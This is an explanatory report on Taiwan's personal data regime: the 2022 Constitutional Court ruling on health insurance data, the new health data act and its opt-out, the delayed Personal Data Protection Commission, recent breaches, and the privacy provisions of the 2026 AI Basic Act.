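# Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Commission, data protection reform and the AI Basic Act

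## The 2022 Constitutional Court ruling on health insurance data

Taiwan regulates personal information through one general statute, the Personal Data Protection Act, *個人資料保護法* (2025) (PDPA), which binds public bodies, companies and individuals. No single authority enforces it. Each ministry enforces it in the industry it oversees, and local governments share the work. In August 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled on a dispute over medical records. It found that the country lacked an independent supervisor for personal data and gave the state three years to legislate. A special law on health insurance data is now in force, but the other part of the response, an independent Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), remains unfinished. In January 2026 Taiwan also enacted an AI Basic Act, a framework law under which the government is to open more data for AI and prevent unnecessary use of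 personal data.

### What the PDPA covers and who enforces it

The PDPA defines personal data as a person's name, date of birth, identity number, fingerprints, occupation, finances, social activities and any other information that can identify that person "directly or indirectly". Article 6 lists six sensitive categories: medical records, medical treatment, genetics, sexual life, health examinations and criminal records. Nobody may collect, process or use sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as an express statutory provision or the person's written consent. The exception at issue in the 2022 case allows government agencies and academic research institutions to use such data for statistics or research on medicine, health or crime prevention. The data must be necessary for the work and, as supplied or disclosed, must not allow anyone to identify a specific person.

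The Act divides data holders into government agencies, which exercise public power, and non-government agencies, which include everyone else, from banks to private individuals. Before collecting ordinary personal data, both need a specific purpose and one of the legal bases listed in the Act. A government agency can rely on its statutory duties, consent, or the absence of any harm to the person's interests. The list for non-government agencies is longer and includes a contract with the person. Using data for a purpose other than the original one, known as secondary use, requires a further legal basis from a separate list.

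The ministry or agency responsible for each industry (the sector regulator) enforces data protection law against non-government agencies, as do municipal and county governments. This is awkward for health data because the Ministry of Health and Welfare regulates hospitals but also oversees the public insurer and runs a large data centre.

### The database and the lawsuit

National Health Insurance began in 1995, and enrolment is compulsory. Clinics, hospitals and pharmacies send the insurer prescriptions, treatment records and test results to claim their fees, so the insurer has a medical history of nearly everyone in the country. In Judgment 111-Hsien-Pan-13 (*111年憲判字第13號判決*, 2022), the Constitutional Court (憲法法庭) traced how researchers came to use these records. The insurer commissioned the National Health Research Institutes, a public foundation, to build a research database, which opened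 to outside users in 2000. That arrangement ended in June 2016, and the insurer now runs its own service centre. The insurer also sends encrypted files to the health ministry's data science centre, which has served outside users since 2011 and holds birth, death and disability records as well.

In May and June 2012, a group of citizens wrote to the insurer to object to the release of their records to third parties for purposes other than running the insurance scheme. They never contested the insurer's own use of the data to pay claims. The insurer rejected their objection, arguing that its data controls were strict and that the research improved medicine. The citizens sued and lost, won a rehearing in 2014, lost again, and exhausted their appeals in 2017.

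In their petition for constitutional review, *憲法解釋聲請書*, Tsai, Chiu and colleagues (蔡, 邱, 2017) objected that the PDPA did not distinguish small, individual uses of data from a compulsory database covering the population. They also objected that an agency could build such a database under a statute that only established the agency, and that people had almost no way to withdraw afterwards.

### What the Court decided

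The Court derived a right to informational privacy from Article 22 of the Constitution, which protects rights that the text does not list. This right gives people control over their data before it is used, normally through consent, and afterwards, including the power to demand deletion or an end to use. The Court also held that encrypted records were still personal data. A record remains personal data if anyone can trace it back to a person by some method, however difficult, and health records vary so much between individuals that re-identification is always conceivable.

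The Court then applied strict scrutiny, a tougher test than it had used in 2005 for a national fingerprint scheme. Clinic visits reveal where someone lives and travels, and treatment histories can reveal domestic violence, pregnancies, workplace injuries and family disease. Strict scrutiny requires the state to pursue a particularly important public interest by the least intrusive effective means, and the benefit must justify the intrusion.

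| Subject | Finding | Vote | Stated consequence if three years passed without legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research exception for sensitive data | Constitutional | 14–1 on clarity, 10–5 on proportionality | No deadline set |
| No independent supervisor | Risk of unconstitutionality | 9–6 | None |
| No clear statutory rules for the insurance database | Unconstitutional | 15–0 | None |
| No right to stop secondary use | Unconstitutional | 12–3 | People may demand that it stop |

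The majority upheld the research exception because it saw no less intrusive alternative that would still work. Fully anonymous data would protect people better, but researchers could no longer select variables and compare them across records. The majority therefore considered removing direct identifiers enough, in principle, for research that served public health.

The court's unanimous finding on the database instead concerned who had authorised it. Taiwan's constitution lets the state restrict rights only through a statute or a regulation that a statute clearly authorises. The insurer and the ministry had written their own administrative rules on who could obtain data and how. The National Health Insurance Act only referred readers to the PDPA, a general framework with no rules for such a database.

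The Court used softer language about supervision, writing that the lack of an independent mechanism left protection insufficient and created a "risk" of unconstitutionality (有違憲之虞), whereas it held that the missing database rules and the missing right to stop use violated the Constitution. A finding of risk identifies a deficiency but, unlike a finding of violation, does not settle that the existing law infringes a right to the extent the Court specifies. Both findings came with the same three-year order to legislate, so the distinction affected the force of the criticism more than what parliament had to do. Justice Hsu Tzong-li (許宗力, 2022), in *111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書*, thought the majority too lenient. Hsu argued that a state that passes compulsorily collected health data to third parties must build the safeguards at the same time, and acts unconstitutionally if it does not.

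The Court left parliament free to choose between one central authority and separate independent mechanisms in different fields. But it insisted that someone independent examine individual applications, because "medical and health purposes" is a broad phrase and some projects under it may not be important enough to justify compulsory use of the data.

Chang Chen-Hung (張), in *111年憲判字第13號判決評析*, argues that the Court reviewed the research exception in isolation when it should have reviewed the insurer's reliance on it, and so gave lawmakers almost no concrete guidance on the safeguards secondary use requires. Justice Tsai Tzung-jen (蔡宗珍, 2022) tried to close part of this gap in *111年憲判字第13號判決部分協同、部分不同意見書*. Tsai read the exception as allowing researchers to receive data but not as authorizing the insurer to hand it over. On that reading, the exception could be constitutional and the database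 still lack a legal basis.

### When the deadline passed

The Court's three-year deadline passed on 12 August 2025 without a health data law or a data protection commission in place. No provision lapsed and the database stayed open, because the Court had attached no sanction to its findings on supervision and database rules. Only the right to stop secondary use took effect automatically. The insurer began accepting opt-out applications the same day, Focus Taiwan reported in *Public can apply to opt out of NHI data use for research* (2025).

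For almost a year after the deadline, the database operated without the statute that all fifteen justices had called for in force. According to Tseng, Juang and Pan, in *Promulgation of the National Health Insurance Data Management Act*, the cabinet approved its bill on 15 May 2025, parliament passed it on 2 December and the president promulgated it on 19 December. The cabinet also had to set a starting date, and the Act took effect on 10 August 2026, as ETTV America (東森美洲電視) reported in *健保新法上路！違規最高罰1千萬 一情況恐關10年* (2026). As for supervision, parliament amended the PDPA in late 2025 to give the future commission its powers, but by late October 2026 it had not passed the bill creating the commission.

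### The National Health Insurance Data Management Act

The law that passed covers only health insurance data, but the Ministry of Health and Welfare (衛生福利部) had first drafted a much broader bill. Its *衛生福利資料管理條例草案總說明* describes a bill covering all health and welfare data held by the ministry and its agencies, including the cancer registry, causes of death, vaccination and HIV files, and reports of domestic violence.

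Under the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* (2025), the insurer must pseudonymise records before sending them to the ministry, so that nobody can tell whose they are without additional information, which the holder must store separately and protect. Government bodies, hospitals and other medical institutions, research institutions and universities established in Taiwan may apply to use the data, as may organisations that a government agency has commissioned. Applicants must seek to improve medical care, reduce health inequalities, serve public health or welfare, advance research, or carry out a government agency's statutory duties.

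Most applicants submit a project plan to a review committee convened by the ministry or the insurer. At least half of the committee's members must be experts, civic group representatives or disinterested members of the public. Approved users work at a designated time and place in a secure environment. They may use their results only within the approved plan, and the results may not identify anyone, directly or indirectly.

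A separate advisory council recommends policy, assesses safeguards and handles disputes over applications and opt-outs. The ministry appoints its members for two-year terms. At least three quarters must be outside experts, representatives of human rights and patient groups, or disinterested members of the public. This gives critics of the database a place on the council but does not make it the independent supervisor that the Court described. The ministry and the insurer hold the data, convene the committees that approve its use and impose the fines.

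Under the Act, secondary use without approval carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, a one-year ban on applications and destruction of the data. Departing from an approved plan, or producing results that identify people, carries a fine of NT$500,000 to NT$2.5 million. The individual responsible is fined separately. Breaking into or disrupting the core systems carries one to seven years in prison, or three to ten years if the offender meant to endanger national security or social stability. The Act also requires users to destroy insurance data obtained before it took effect, except where government bodies use the data for statutory duties. Approved projects still running may continue, subject to most of the new rules.

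### How the opt-out works

A person can withdraw all or part of their insurance data from secondary use. *全民健康保險資料管理條例 QA* (2025), published by the insurer (健保署), says that applicants can do so at a regional office or through the insurer's mobile app, that they can reverse the choice at any time, and that it does not affect their coverage. The insurer then has 30 days to mark the record. The mark prevents future release to outside users but does not recall data already supplied. The insurer also still sends a pseudonymised copy to the ministry.

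For the Act's first 30 days, from 10 August 2026, the ministry and the insurer had to stop accepting new research applications so that people could decide whether to opt out. The law treats anyone who stayed silent as having consented, although they can still opt out later. This is a weaker standard than the PDPA sets for ordinary data, where consent to secondary use counts only if the person has made a separate statement after learning of the new purpose, its scope and the effect of agreeing or refusing. The research exception does not depend on consent, so the presumption changes little in law, but it lets officials describe the database as based on consent.

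Two exceptions override an opt-out. One covers imminent danger to life, body or property; only government bodies may invoke it, and they must publish their reasons. The other is considerably wider, covering government agencies carrying out statutory duties and requests from courts, prosecutors and supervisory authorities. An agency using this second exception applies in writing to the insurer and skips the review committee and the secure environment. The Court's fallback right of August 2025 had no such exception and expressly extended to data supplied to government agencies, so the Act narrowed a right that people had held for a year.

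Neither the insurer's guidance nor the press reports on the Act's start give the number of people who have opted out, so nobody outside the insurer can judge how far the opt-out has affected research.

### Completeness against control

The main argument for a complete database is that letting people leave could bias the sample. If people with psychiatric diagnoses, for example, leave more often than others, the remaining records will misrepresent how common those conditions are and how well treatments work. The health ministry made this argument to the Court in 2022, but it presented the bias as a possibility and did not estimate its size. Researchers also cite cost, because existing records let them study questions for which recruiting a new sample would be impractical.

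The plaintiffs replied that they did not want to destroy the integrity of the database. They objected that the law forced everyone's records into every qualifying study, whatever its importance. In a later brief, *憲法解釋聲請理由書(四)* (2022), they added that research ethics review does not examine how important a study is to the public. Justice Hsieh Ming-yan (謝銘洋, 2022) went further in *111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書* and argued that the public interest has real meaning only where the state fully respects informational privacy.

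A rival bill in parliament from the legislator Lin Yueh-chin and 20 colleagues would have required prior consent and prompt notice to people each time their data was used. In a report to parliament, *審查行政院函請審議「全民健康保險資料管理條例草案」、委員林月琴等21人擬具「全民健康保險資料管理條例草案」2案* (2025), the ministry argued that the Court had asked for control after the fact and that, with more than 300 applications a year, individual notices would pester the public. The ministry read the judgment correctly, but its argument against notices is weaker. A searchable public register or an annual summary would also inform people without a message for every project, and the Act now requires periodic publication of approved cases.

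Lawmakers sided with the ministry on consent but adopted three ideas from the rival bill that the ministry had opposed: a ban on profit-making use, a requirement that universities and institutions be established in Taiwan, and a 15-year period for sharing industrial benefits.

The dispute has since moved to the exception for statutory duties. In the title of a statement listed in Chan Meng-Chiao's law thesis, *數位健康資料的利用與隱私保護* (詹, 2026), the Taiwan Association for Human Rights complains that the opt-out is lost in the name of "statutory powers". The objection has force. Sampling bias may justify limits on withdrawal from research, but the Act lets people withdraw from research and not from government use, where the ministry's argument about samples is less relevant.

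### Companies and AI

A company cannot obtain the data to build a commercial AI product. Companies are not among the eligible applicants, and the Act forbids applications for commercial profit. A firm might conceivably qualify as an organisation commissioned by a government agency, but the ban would still apply.

The Act does not, however, prevent hospitals and universities from training a diagnostic model for an approved medical or research purpose. If the results yield industrial benefits within 15 years of the application, the applicant must pay a share into the National Health Insurance Fund. The ministry's June 2025 report gives patents, trade secrets and technology transfer as examples of such benefits. The law therefore allows for some research to end up in products, but it bars anyone from applying with profit as the aim. Which projects count as profit-seeking will depend on the ministry's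 regulations and on how reviewers treat joint projects with industry.

The insurer's guidance allows users to take out only aggregate data or statistical results that fit the research purpose. The Act does not mention AI or specify whether a trained model, which can retain traces of individual records, counts as such a result.

Chan finds the Act narrower than the European Health Data Space, the EU's 2025 regulation on sharing health records, and recommends admitting more users through university-industry partnerships. Similar complaints came up at a hearing at the legislature on 16 September 2026. Cheng (鄭, 2026), in *立委王正旭攜手醫師公會全聯會 研議醫療資訊應用及AI 沙盒法制化*, reports that the health law scholar Liu Han-hsi said researchers cannot get clear answers about data, obtain it or use it. An association of research-based drug companies said that unpredictable applications and incompatible formats make it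 harder to train and test medical AI. Wang Cheng-hsu, the legislator who co-hosted the hearing, pointed out that the cancer registry, screening results, death statistics and hospital records still lack clear rules for research and linkage. The ministry's abandoned draft would have covered the first three.

Liu's team is drafting a law for a medical AI "sandbox", a supervised trial with a fixed scope and duration. Analysts would work on the data without removing the originals from a controlled environment. Wang described the hearing as consultation before any formal bill. The office preparing the PDPC noted in a written opinion that Taiwan's existing sandboxes for finance and unmanned vehicles give no exemption from the PDPA's rules on collecting and using data. It recommended seeking the commission's views on any medical sandbox during consultation or review.

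## The commission: its powers on paper and its missing organic act

The Preparatory Office is a temporary body that the cabinet set up on 5 December 2023 to plan the Personal Data Protection Commission. Its provisional rules, *個人資料保護委員會籌備處暫行組織規程*, place it under the cabinet and make it responsible for drafting laws and interpreting the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA). Sector regulators and local governments still carry out inspections and impose fines. The commission can take over only after parliament passes its organic act, which would create it and set its membership, and the cabinet brings the matching PDPA amendments into force.

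### Two rounds of amendment

Parliament first amended the PDPA in May 2023, after criminals had used leaked customer records to pick targets for fraud. Until then, a regulator that found poor data security had to order the company to fix it, and could impose a fine only if the company missed the deadline. The government's explanation of the amendments, *個人資料保護法第一條之一、第四十八條、第五十六條修正總說明*, described the fines as too low to make companies spend on security. Parliament therefore let regulators fine companies immediately and raised the maximum to NT$15 million, about US$500,000. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the higher fines applied as soon as the amendments were published. Article 1-1, added by the same amendments, named the PDPC as the authority for the whole Act but has never taken effect.

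The second round of amendments to the Personal Data Protection Act passed on 17 October 2025, and the president promulgated them on 11 November. They set out the commission's powers and leave their start date to the cabinet. They do not change the legal bases for collecting and using data, although academics and civic groups had discussed the Act's deficiencies for years, as the Judicial Reform Foundation pointed out in its opinion on the December 2024 draft. The Preparatory Office treats a wider revision of the Act as later work for itself and the commission.

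### Outside supervision of government agencies

At present, government agencies answer to their superior agencies for data protection. The amendments promulgated in November 2025 keep that arrangement and add the PDPC as an outside supervisor. Under Articles 21-1 and 21-2, each agency reports every year on how it manages personal data, normally to its superior. The President's Office, the National Security Council, the five branches of government, and municipal and county governments report to the PDPC instead. Superiors audit the agencies below them and pass the results to the PDPC, which can also audit any agency directly.

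If the PDPC suspects a violation by a government agency, it can demand documents and explanations or send inspectors (Article 21-3). The agency must cooperate unless the law requires secrecy. After finding a violation, the PDPC sets a deadline for correction and may publish the name of an agency that misses it (Article 21-4). Individual officials face discipline under the existing civil service rules.

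Article 21-5 exempts intelligence agencies from all these checks. In its article-by-article explanation of the amendments, the Legislative Yuan justifies this by saying that the personal data they hold largely overlaps with secret material, and cites oversight by parliament and the agencies' own inspectors. The rest of the PDPA still binds the agencies, but no outside data protection body would check whether they follow it. How many bodies are exempt will depend on the definition of an intelligence agency, which the Preparatory Office has put in its draft changes to the PDPA's enforcement rules.

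Each government agency must also have a data protection officer (Article 18). The agency's head gives the role to someone who already holds another post, and must provide staff and resources. The agency may not penalise its staff for carrying out data protection duties lawfully. Under the draft rules, these officers report regularly and directly to the head, who also appoints them. An early draft would have let the PDPC require officers at certain companies, but the cabinet's bill dropped the idea, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The legislative explanation cites the strain on organisations and resources, and notes that the 2022 judgment arose from a government database.

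### The election commission leak

In October 2026, Taiwan Forward (台灣前進陣線) revealed that the Central Election Commission's website had exposed the identity numbers of 1,573 candidates. When anyone opened a search page for candidates' asset declarations, their browser automatically downloaded a file containing the numbers. The election commission replied that not every visitor could obtain the numbers and that the file appeared as garbled text. Taiwan Forward answered that the text was garbled only because the server had not labelled the file's encoding, and that the numbers were still legible because they consist of Latin letters and digits. Li (李, 2026) reported both accounts in *游盈隆為個資外洩道歉 台灣前進促全面清查「宏碁資訊」承包項目*.

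The election commission's chair, You Ying-lung, apologised on 29 October, and the agency blamed its contractor, an Acer company. Its officials had found 32 IP addresses in the access logs but had not yet checked whether any were abroad, according to Chin (金, 2026), in *1573人個資外洩！32個IP有無境外介入？*. They also could not tell from the logs whether anyone had kept a copy.

Current law requires the election commission to notify the candidates. Under Article 12 of the PDPA, an agency must give notice "after investigation" when its violation of the Act leads to a leak. The enforcement rules require the agency to act immediately and to describe the leak and its response. An agency can still delay by arguing that it has not finished investigating, or that a leak caused by someone else's mistake involved no violation of its own. Taiwan Forward complained that the press conference had not explained how the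 candidates would be notified or what the notice would contain. The PDPA does not require a report to any authority, although the election commission said it had notified the responsible authorities immediately.

The amended Article 12 removes both conditions, so the election commission's duty to notify would begin when it learned of the leak. It would also have to contain the damage and keep records for inspection. If the leak met a threshold that the PDPC has yet to set, the election commission would have to report it to the PDPC and to its own supervising body.

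The PDPC could then inspect the election commission, order corrections and name it publicly if it did not comply, but could not fine it, because the fines in Articles 47 to 49 apply only to non-government agencies. Naming it would add little, since the press had already done so and its chair had apologised. Inspection would be more useful, because the public currently depends on the election commission and its contractor to establish what went wrong.

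### Inspections and fines for companies

Companies face tougher measures. Under Article 22, the PDPC may ask for a statement, demand documents or enter premises if it suspects a violation or considers a compliance check necessary. It may also copy or seize evidence and bring technical and legal specialists. Sector regulators already have similar powers to enter and seize, so the main change is who holds them. Article 24 lets a company object to these steps during an inspection. If the PDPC finds a violation, Article 25 lets it forbid further use of the data, order deletion, confiscate or destroy unlawfully collected data, and publish the names of the company and the person responsible. It must choose the measure that harms the company least.

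| Violation by a company | Fine | When the authority can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful collection or use, including of sensitive data | NT$50,000–500,000 | At once |
| Failure to notify people of a breach | NT$20,000–200,000 | After a missed correction deadline |
| Failure to report a breach, contain it or keep records | NT$20,000–200,000 | At once |
| Poor data security | NT$20,000–2 million | At once; NT$150,000–15 million after a missed deadline |
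| Serious failure of data security | NT$150,000–15 million | At once |
| Refusing an inspection without good reason | NT$20,000–200,000 | At once |

The penalties are lopsided. A company that deliberately uses medical records without a legal basis risks a fine of at most NT$500,000 for each penalty, one thirtieth of the maximum for failing to protect them from theft. Certain violations committed for unlawful gain or to harm someone carry up to five years in prison, but misuse that falls short of a crime faces only a weak administrative penalty. Regulators can also punish a company immediately for failing to report a breach to them, but must give it a second chance if it fails to tell the people affected.

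Several breaches in autumn 2026 tested the existing rules. Legislators cited 690,000 records stolen from a travel platform and about 100,000 leaked from the foreign ministry's consular bureau, according to 報新聞's *個資外洩頻傳 林宜敬：72小時內修補、通報、通知客戶* (2026). The digital affairs minister, Lin Yi-jing, said the government was asking companies to report breaches to their regulators and notify customers within 72 hours. Lin had earlier blamed a fully automated AI agent developed in China for an attack on the e-commerce service provider 91APP, as Chang (張, 2026) reported in *NCC主秘赴立院備詢人事案 藍白質疑代理權限*.

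The 72-hour reporting deadline comes from rules that each ministry writes for its own industry. Ken-Ying Tseng, a data protection lawyer, explains in *走向新時代的個資法* (曾更瑩, 2025) that some ministries require reports of every incident and others only of major ones. The amendments would send all reports to the PDPC, which would forward them to the sector regulator. Before parliament passed the amendments, Tseng supported a general duty to report but objected that the cabinet's draft left the details to later regulations. Tseng preferred a common standard in the Act itself, but the final text still leaves the threshold and deadline to regulations. Tseng also suggests exempting low-risk incidents from the duty to notify individuals, such as those where the stolen data is encrypted or already public. This would spare people pointless warnings but give companies a reason to play down the risk.

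### The six-year transition

The 2023 version of Article 1-1 would have moved every power of the sector regulators and local governments to the PDPC on the day it opened. Parliament deleted that clause in 2025. According to the legislative explanation, non-government agencies are too numerous and varied for one new body to take over supervising them all at once.

Article 51-1 allows up to six years from the PDPC's opening to move businesses from their present regulators to the PDPC. The PDPC proposes a list of businesses that will stay with those regulators for now, and the cabinet announces it. Every two years, the PDPC consults the other agencies and asks the cabinet to shorten the list. According to the Preparatory Office's presentation, *114年11月11日總統公布之個人資料保護法修正重點介紹*, businesses with no clear regulator come under the PDPC first, and officials have already completed an initial survey and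 negotiations with the ministries.

The PDPC would immediately take over supervising government agencies, receiving all breach reports and deciding on restrictions on sending data abroad. If a hospital on the list leaked its records, for example, it would report to the PDPC, but its existing regulator would inspect and fine it. The hospital could then appeal to the PDPC against the fine. Article 53-1 sends such appeals to the PDPC so that one body decides how to interpret the Act. If the regulator is itself an independent agency, the appeal goes straight to court instead.

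The main argument for a gradual transfer is capacity. The Preparatory Office was planned to start with only 40 to 50 staff, and some sector regulators have experience that a new commission would lack. The financial regulator appears to enforce the PDPA more aggressively than its counterparts, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). The digital ministry inspected online retailers 13 times in 2025, and the number of retailers using a service that masks customers' details on deliveries rose from three to eight, according to a March 2026 summary of closed investigations from the Control Yuan (監察院), the government watchdog.

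Businesses will keep facing different standards of enforcement for years. The six-year transition starts only when the PDPC opens, so each month of delay in parliament postpones its end. If the commission opened in early 2027, ministries could keep policing their own industries until 2033, more than a decade after the Constitutional Court's ruling.

### The organic bill

AmCham Taiwan reported in *Preparing Taiwan's Data Protection Agency* that the Preparatory Office planned to send a draft organic act to the cabinet in 2024. The cabinet approved its bill on 27 March 2025. The bill provides for five to seven commissioners with renewable four-year terms, according to the Taipei Times (2025). On 28 May 2025, two parliamentary committees finished reviewing the bill and sent it to cross-party negotiations led by the Speaker. The government had hoped to open the commission that August. In October,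 parliament passed the PDPA amendments, which gave the commission detailed powers, but did not pass the organic act that would create it.

The Control Yuan's summary shows the bill still waiting for those negotiations in March 2026, but does not identify any disputed clause. The delay could reflect a disagreement over the commission's design or a low place on the agenda. The parties do seem to have some interest in data protection. By AmCham's account, legislators from all three main parties had proposed PDPA bills by 2024, including plans to double fines and require notice of breaches. According to NYCU's *Professors participate in Judiciary and Organic Laws and Statutes Committee*, two law professors at a hearing on the organic law were concerned that small domestic firms might end up under the strictest control while foreign technology companies escaped it, and they recommended a tiered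 approach.

On 29 October 2026, the day of the election commission's apology, Taiwan Forward noted that the PDPC still consisted only of its Preparatory Office and that the 2025 amendments had no start date. It urged the parties to agree on a timetable and pass the organic act before the parliamentary session ended.

### How independent the commission would be

The legislative explanation describes the PDPC as an independent agency, which under Taiwanese law exercises its powers without direction from other bodies unless a statute provides otherwise. This status is supported by Article 53-1, under which challenges to PDPC decisions would go directly to the administrative courts. The normal first step, an appeal to the cabinet, would have let ministers overturn the decisions of a body that supervises them.

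The cabinet would nevertheless keep some influence. It chooses when the amendments take effect and makes the final decision on which businesses stay with the ministries during the transition. Renewable terms could also make commissioners reluctant to offend whoever decides their reappointment. The bill gives the commission two aims that can conflict: protecting privacy and promoting the reasonable use of personal data. Even so, the commission would be far more independent than the present arrangement, in which the cabinet's own Preparatory Office interprets the law and ministries enforce it.

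If the final act requires parliament to approve commissioners, the commission could legally exist with nobody to run it. This has happened at the National Communications Commission (NCC), the telecoms and broadcasting regulator, whose members also need parliament's approval. In July 2026 the cabinet nominated seven people to fill four vacancies and replace three members whose terms were ending, according to CNA's *政院再提NCC委員名單 7人專長橫跨電信傳播法律領域* (2026). By 9 November parliament had confirmed none of them and every seat was empty. When the NCC's chief secretary, whom the cabinet had put in charge, came to parliament to answer questions, opposition legislators disputed the official's authority to do so.

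Vacancies at the NCC have already held up data protection rules. In May 2024 an official of the ruling party said on television that telecom data could show how much the crowds at a protest overlapped with those at party rallies. The NCC made mobile operators revise their customer contracts, then drafted rules requiring them to disclose how they make user data unidentifiable and to have the method certified. The Control Yuan found in its investigation report on information privacy, *調查報告*, that the NCC could not adopt the rules because it had lost more than half its members.

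Letting the premier appoint data protection commissioners alone would avoid such a deadlock, but it would give the cabinet more control over its own supervisor. Parliament could instead require its consent to appointments and let outgoing members stay until their successors arrive, although letting members stay would not help a new commission fill its first seats.

### What the Control Yuan found

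The same investigation, which covers events up to October 2025, examined what the government had done since the 2022 judgment. Its sharpest criticism concerns Taiwan's failure to obtain an EU "adequacy" decision, which would let companies send personal data from the EU to Taiwan without arranging extra safeguards. Taiwan's cabinet made this a goal in May 2018, and officials held talks with the EU from 2019 to 2021, but Taiwan could not offer an independent supervisor. South Korea opened its data protection commission in August 2020 and obtained an adequacy decision in December 2021. The Control Yuan called Taiwan's lack of progress after more than seven years a failure of government and held the cabinet responsible.

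The cabinet deserves much of the blame, since it approved an organic bill only in March 2025, five months before the Court's deadline. Parliament shares responsibility for the later delay, because the bill had cleared committee by the end of May. Creating the commission would not by itself secure an EU adequacy decision, because EU law requires the supervisor to function effectively. The Preparatory Office also told investigators that the PDPC should decide, once it was operating, whether to pursue the application at all.

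The investigators also asked who decides whether cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' devices, count as personal data. The Preparatory Office said the answer depended on the case and that sector regulators oversaw websites. The digital ministry said the data protection authority should interpret the law, and the NCC wanted general guidance. Among Taiwanese airlines, China Airlines made visitors accept cookies to use its site, Tigerair Taiwan assumed consent, and EVA Air and Starlux let visitors choose. A single authority could give a binding answer, though officials told the investigators that cookies containing no personal data would need a separate law.

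A related gap concerns data stripped of names and other identifiers. In December 2024 and March 2025, the digital ministry asked the Preparatory Office to define de-identification, pseudonymisation and anonymisation in the PDPA, but the cabinet's bill left the definitions out. The ministry has published guidance on techniques that protect privacy while allowing analysis, such as adding statistical noise to data. The Control Yuan judged this guidance too vague and too weak in legal force to persuade public bodies and companies to adopt the techniques.

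## What the AI Basic Act says about open data and privacy

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act (*人工智慧基本法*, 2026) on 23 December 2025, two months after the PDPA amendments, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. Its 20 articles require the government to fund AI, supply data for it, classify its risks and protect people from its harms. The Act imposes no obligations on companies, as the law firm Lee and Li points out in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), and it contains no penalties. A company that misuses personal data to build a model therefore answers to the regulators under the PDPA.

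The Act puts the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which promotes research, in charge. According to the Taipei Times, the two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party, voted for this over the objections of the ruling party, which argued that basic laws traditionally name no authority. Yu, Hsieh and Liu (2026), in *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act*, think this choice built a preference for innovation into the Act. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) does much of the practical work, including risk classification and data policy.

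### The three data articles

Article 4 lists seven principles that the government must follow when it promotes AI. Under the principle on privacy and data governance, the government must protect personal data, respect trade secrets, prevent leaks and use as little data as possible (data minimisation). It must also promote the opening and reuse of "non-sensitive" data, within the limits of the constitutional right to privacy.

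Article 13 requires the government to set up mechanisms for opening, sharing and reusing data, review its laws regularly, and work to improve the quality and quantity of data for AI. The government must also ensure that AI training and outputs reflect Taiwan's cultural diversity and protect intellectual property.

A shortage of Chinese-language material explains much of this. In a 2025 report on AI policy, the Control Yuan (監察院) examined TAIDE, an NSTC-backed language model for users of Traditional Chinese. The model's developers had only 58 training datasets from the public sector, and the government's open data platform held complete versions of just two. Only 2% of government websites had a public-domain notice that allowed developers to copy their text directly. The Control Yuan blamed the cabinet and MODA, and said the older open data policy's aims of convenience and transparency no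 longer met the need.

Under Article 14, which covers privacy, sector regulators are to consult the data protection authority and avoid unnecessary collection, processing or use of personal data when people develop and apply AI. They must also promote data protection by default, where a system's standard settings expose as little data as possible, and by design, where engineers build in safeguards from the start. The Chinese text uses "shall" (應) only for the duty to promote these practices, although the English rendering in Chambers applies it to both duties. Neither duty binds developers directly. A regulator would first have to decide what "unnecessary" means in its industry and write that into rules it has the power to enforce.

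None of these articles gives individuals an enforceable right. Commenting on the NSTC's draft of July 2024, the Judicial Reform Foundation asked for legal rights to withdraw, to demand minimal use of one's data and to have a genuine alternative. While the parties were negotiating the final text, the foundation called the seven principles vague in *Is Anyone There?* and asked for rights to an explanation of automated decisions and to opt out of them. Parliament added none of these rights, so a person who thinks an AI developer has used too much of their data must still rely on the PDPA.

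### What counts as "non-sensitive" data

The Act does not define "non-sensitive", and how much data the government should open depends heavily on the definition. Lawyers commonly use "sensitive personal data" for the six categories in Article 6 of the PDPA, such as medical and criminal records, as in the Taiwan Bar Association article *淺談當前人工智慧發展的若干重要法律議題* (2024). The Taiwan Association for Human Rights read the 2024 draft the same way in *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* and feared a conflict with the PDPA. On this reading, salaries, home addresses and school records are all "non-sensitive", and the government has a duty to promote their reuse.

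The cabinet's explanation of the bill defined "non-sensitive" more narrowly, as "not personal or confidential" (非個人或機敏), according to the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin (章忠信, 2026) in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*. Under this definition, even an ordinary list of names and addresses falls outside the duty to open data.

The Act's wording supports an argument against the cabinet's definition. A rival bill from the Taiwan People's Party used a clearer phrase, data assets "that are not personal data", but parliament enacted the vaguer word. An explanatory note can guide a court but does not have the force of the Act.

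Even so, the cabinet's definition is more convincing. The sentence it explains passed into law almost unchanged and makes all opening of data subject to the constitutional right to privacy. As the Constitutional Court described it in 2022, that right covers more than the six sensitive categories. MODA also appears to follow the cabinet's definition. In October 2026 its deputy minister, Hou Yi-hsiu, said the government would give priority to data that involves no personal information and is licensed by its owners, as Lin Cheng-chih (林承志, 2026) reported in *數發部研議AI資料使用報酬，費率與分配方式待訂*.

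The choice of definition would matter less in practice than the rights group feared. Article 1 of the AI Basic Act leaves anything the Act does not regulate to other laws, and the Act contains no legal basis for disclosing personal data. So an agency publishing people's addresses for AI training would still need one under the PDPA.

Records without names are harder to classify. If agencies strictly apply the Court's view that traceable records remain personal data, they will have to withhold many of the detailed records that are most useful for AI. But if "non-sensitive" simply means "not identifying", some data about what people do online could qualify for release. The Control Yuan warned that cookies and tracking pixels, which collect such data, can threaten privacy even when their main purpose is not to identify anyone.

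### Whether Article 11 can loosen the PDPA

Article 11 requires the government to provide "reasonable use", support and subsidies for AI development and to improve the relevant rules. If the interpretation or application of those rules conflicts with other rules, the government is to give priority to new technology and services, provided it respects the principles in Article 4.

Article 5 of the NSTC's July 2024 draft similarly barred interpreting other laws in ways that hindered new technology. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights warned that this could place the AI law above the PDPA, financial supervision and medical device law, and so remove the existing controls on where AI developers get their data. The cabinet's August 2025 bill did not contain the present wording. Chang Chung-hsin traces it to bills from KMT legislators, and the priority for new technology came from the bill by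 Ko Ju-chun and 36 colleagues. Parliament kept that priority and the condition about Article 4, but dropped the requirement in Ko's bill that the state amend other laws where necessary.

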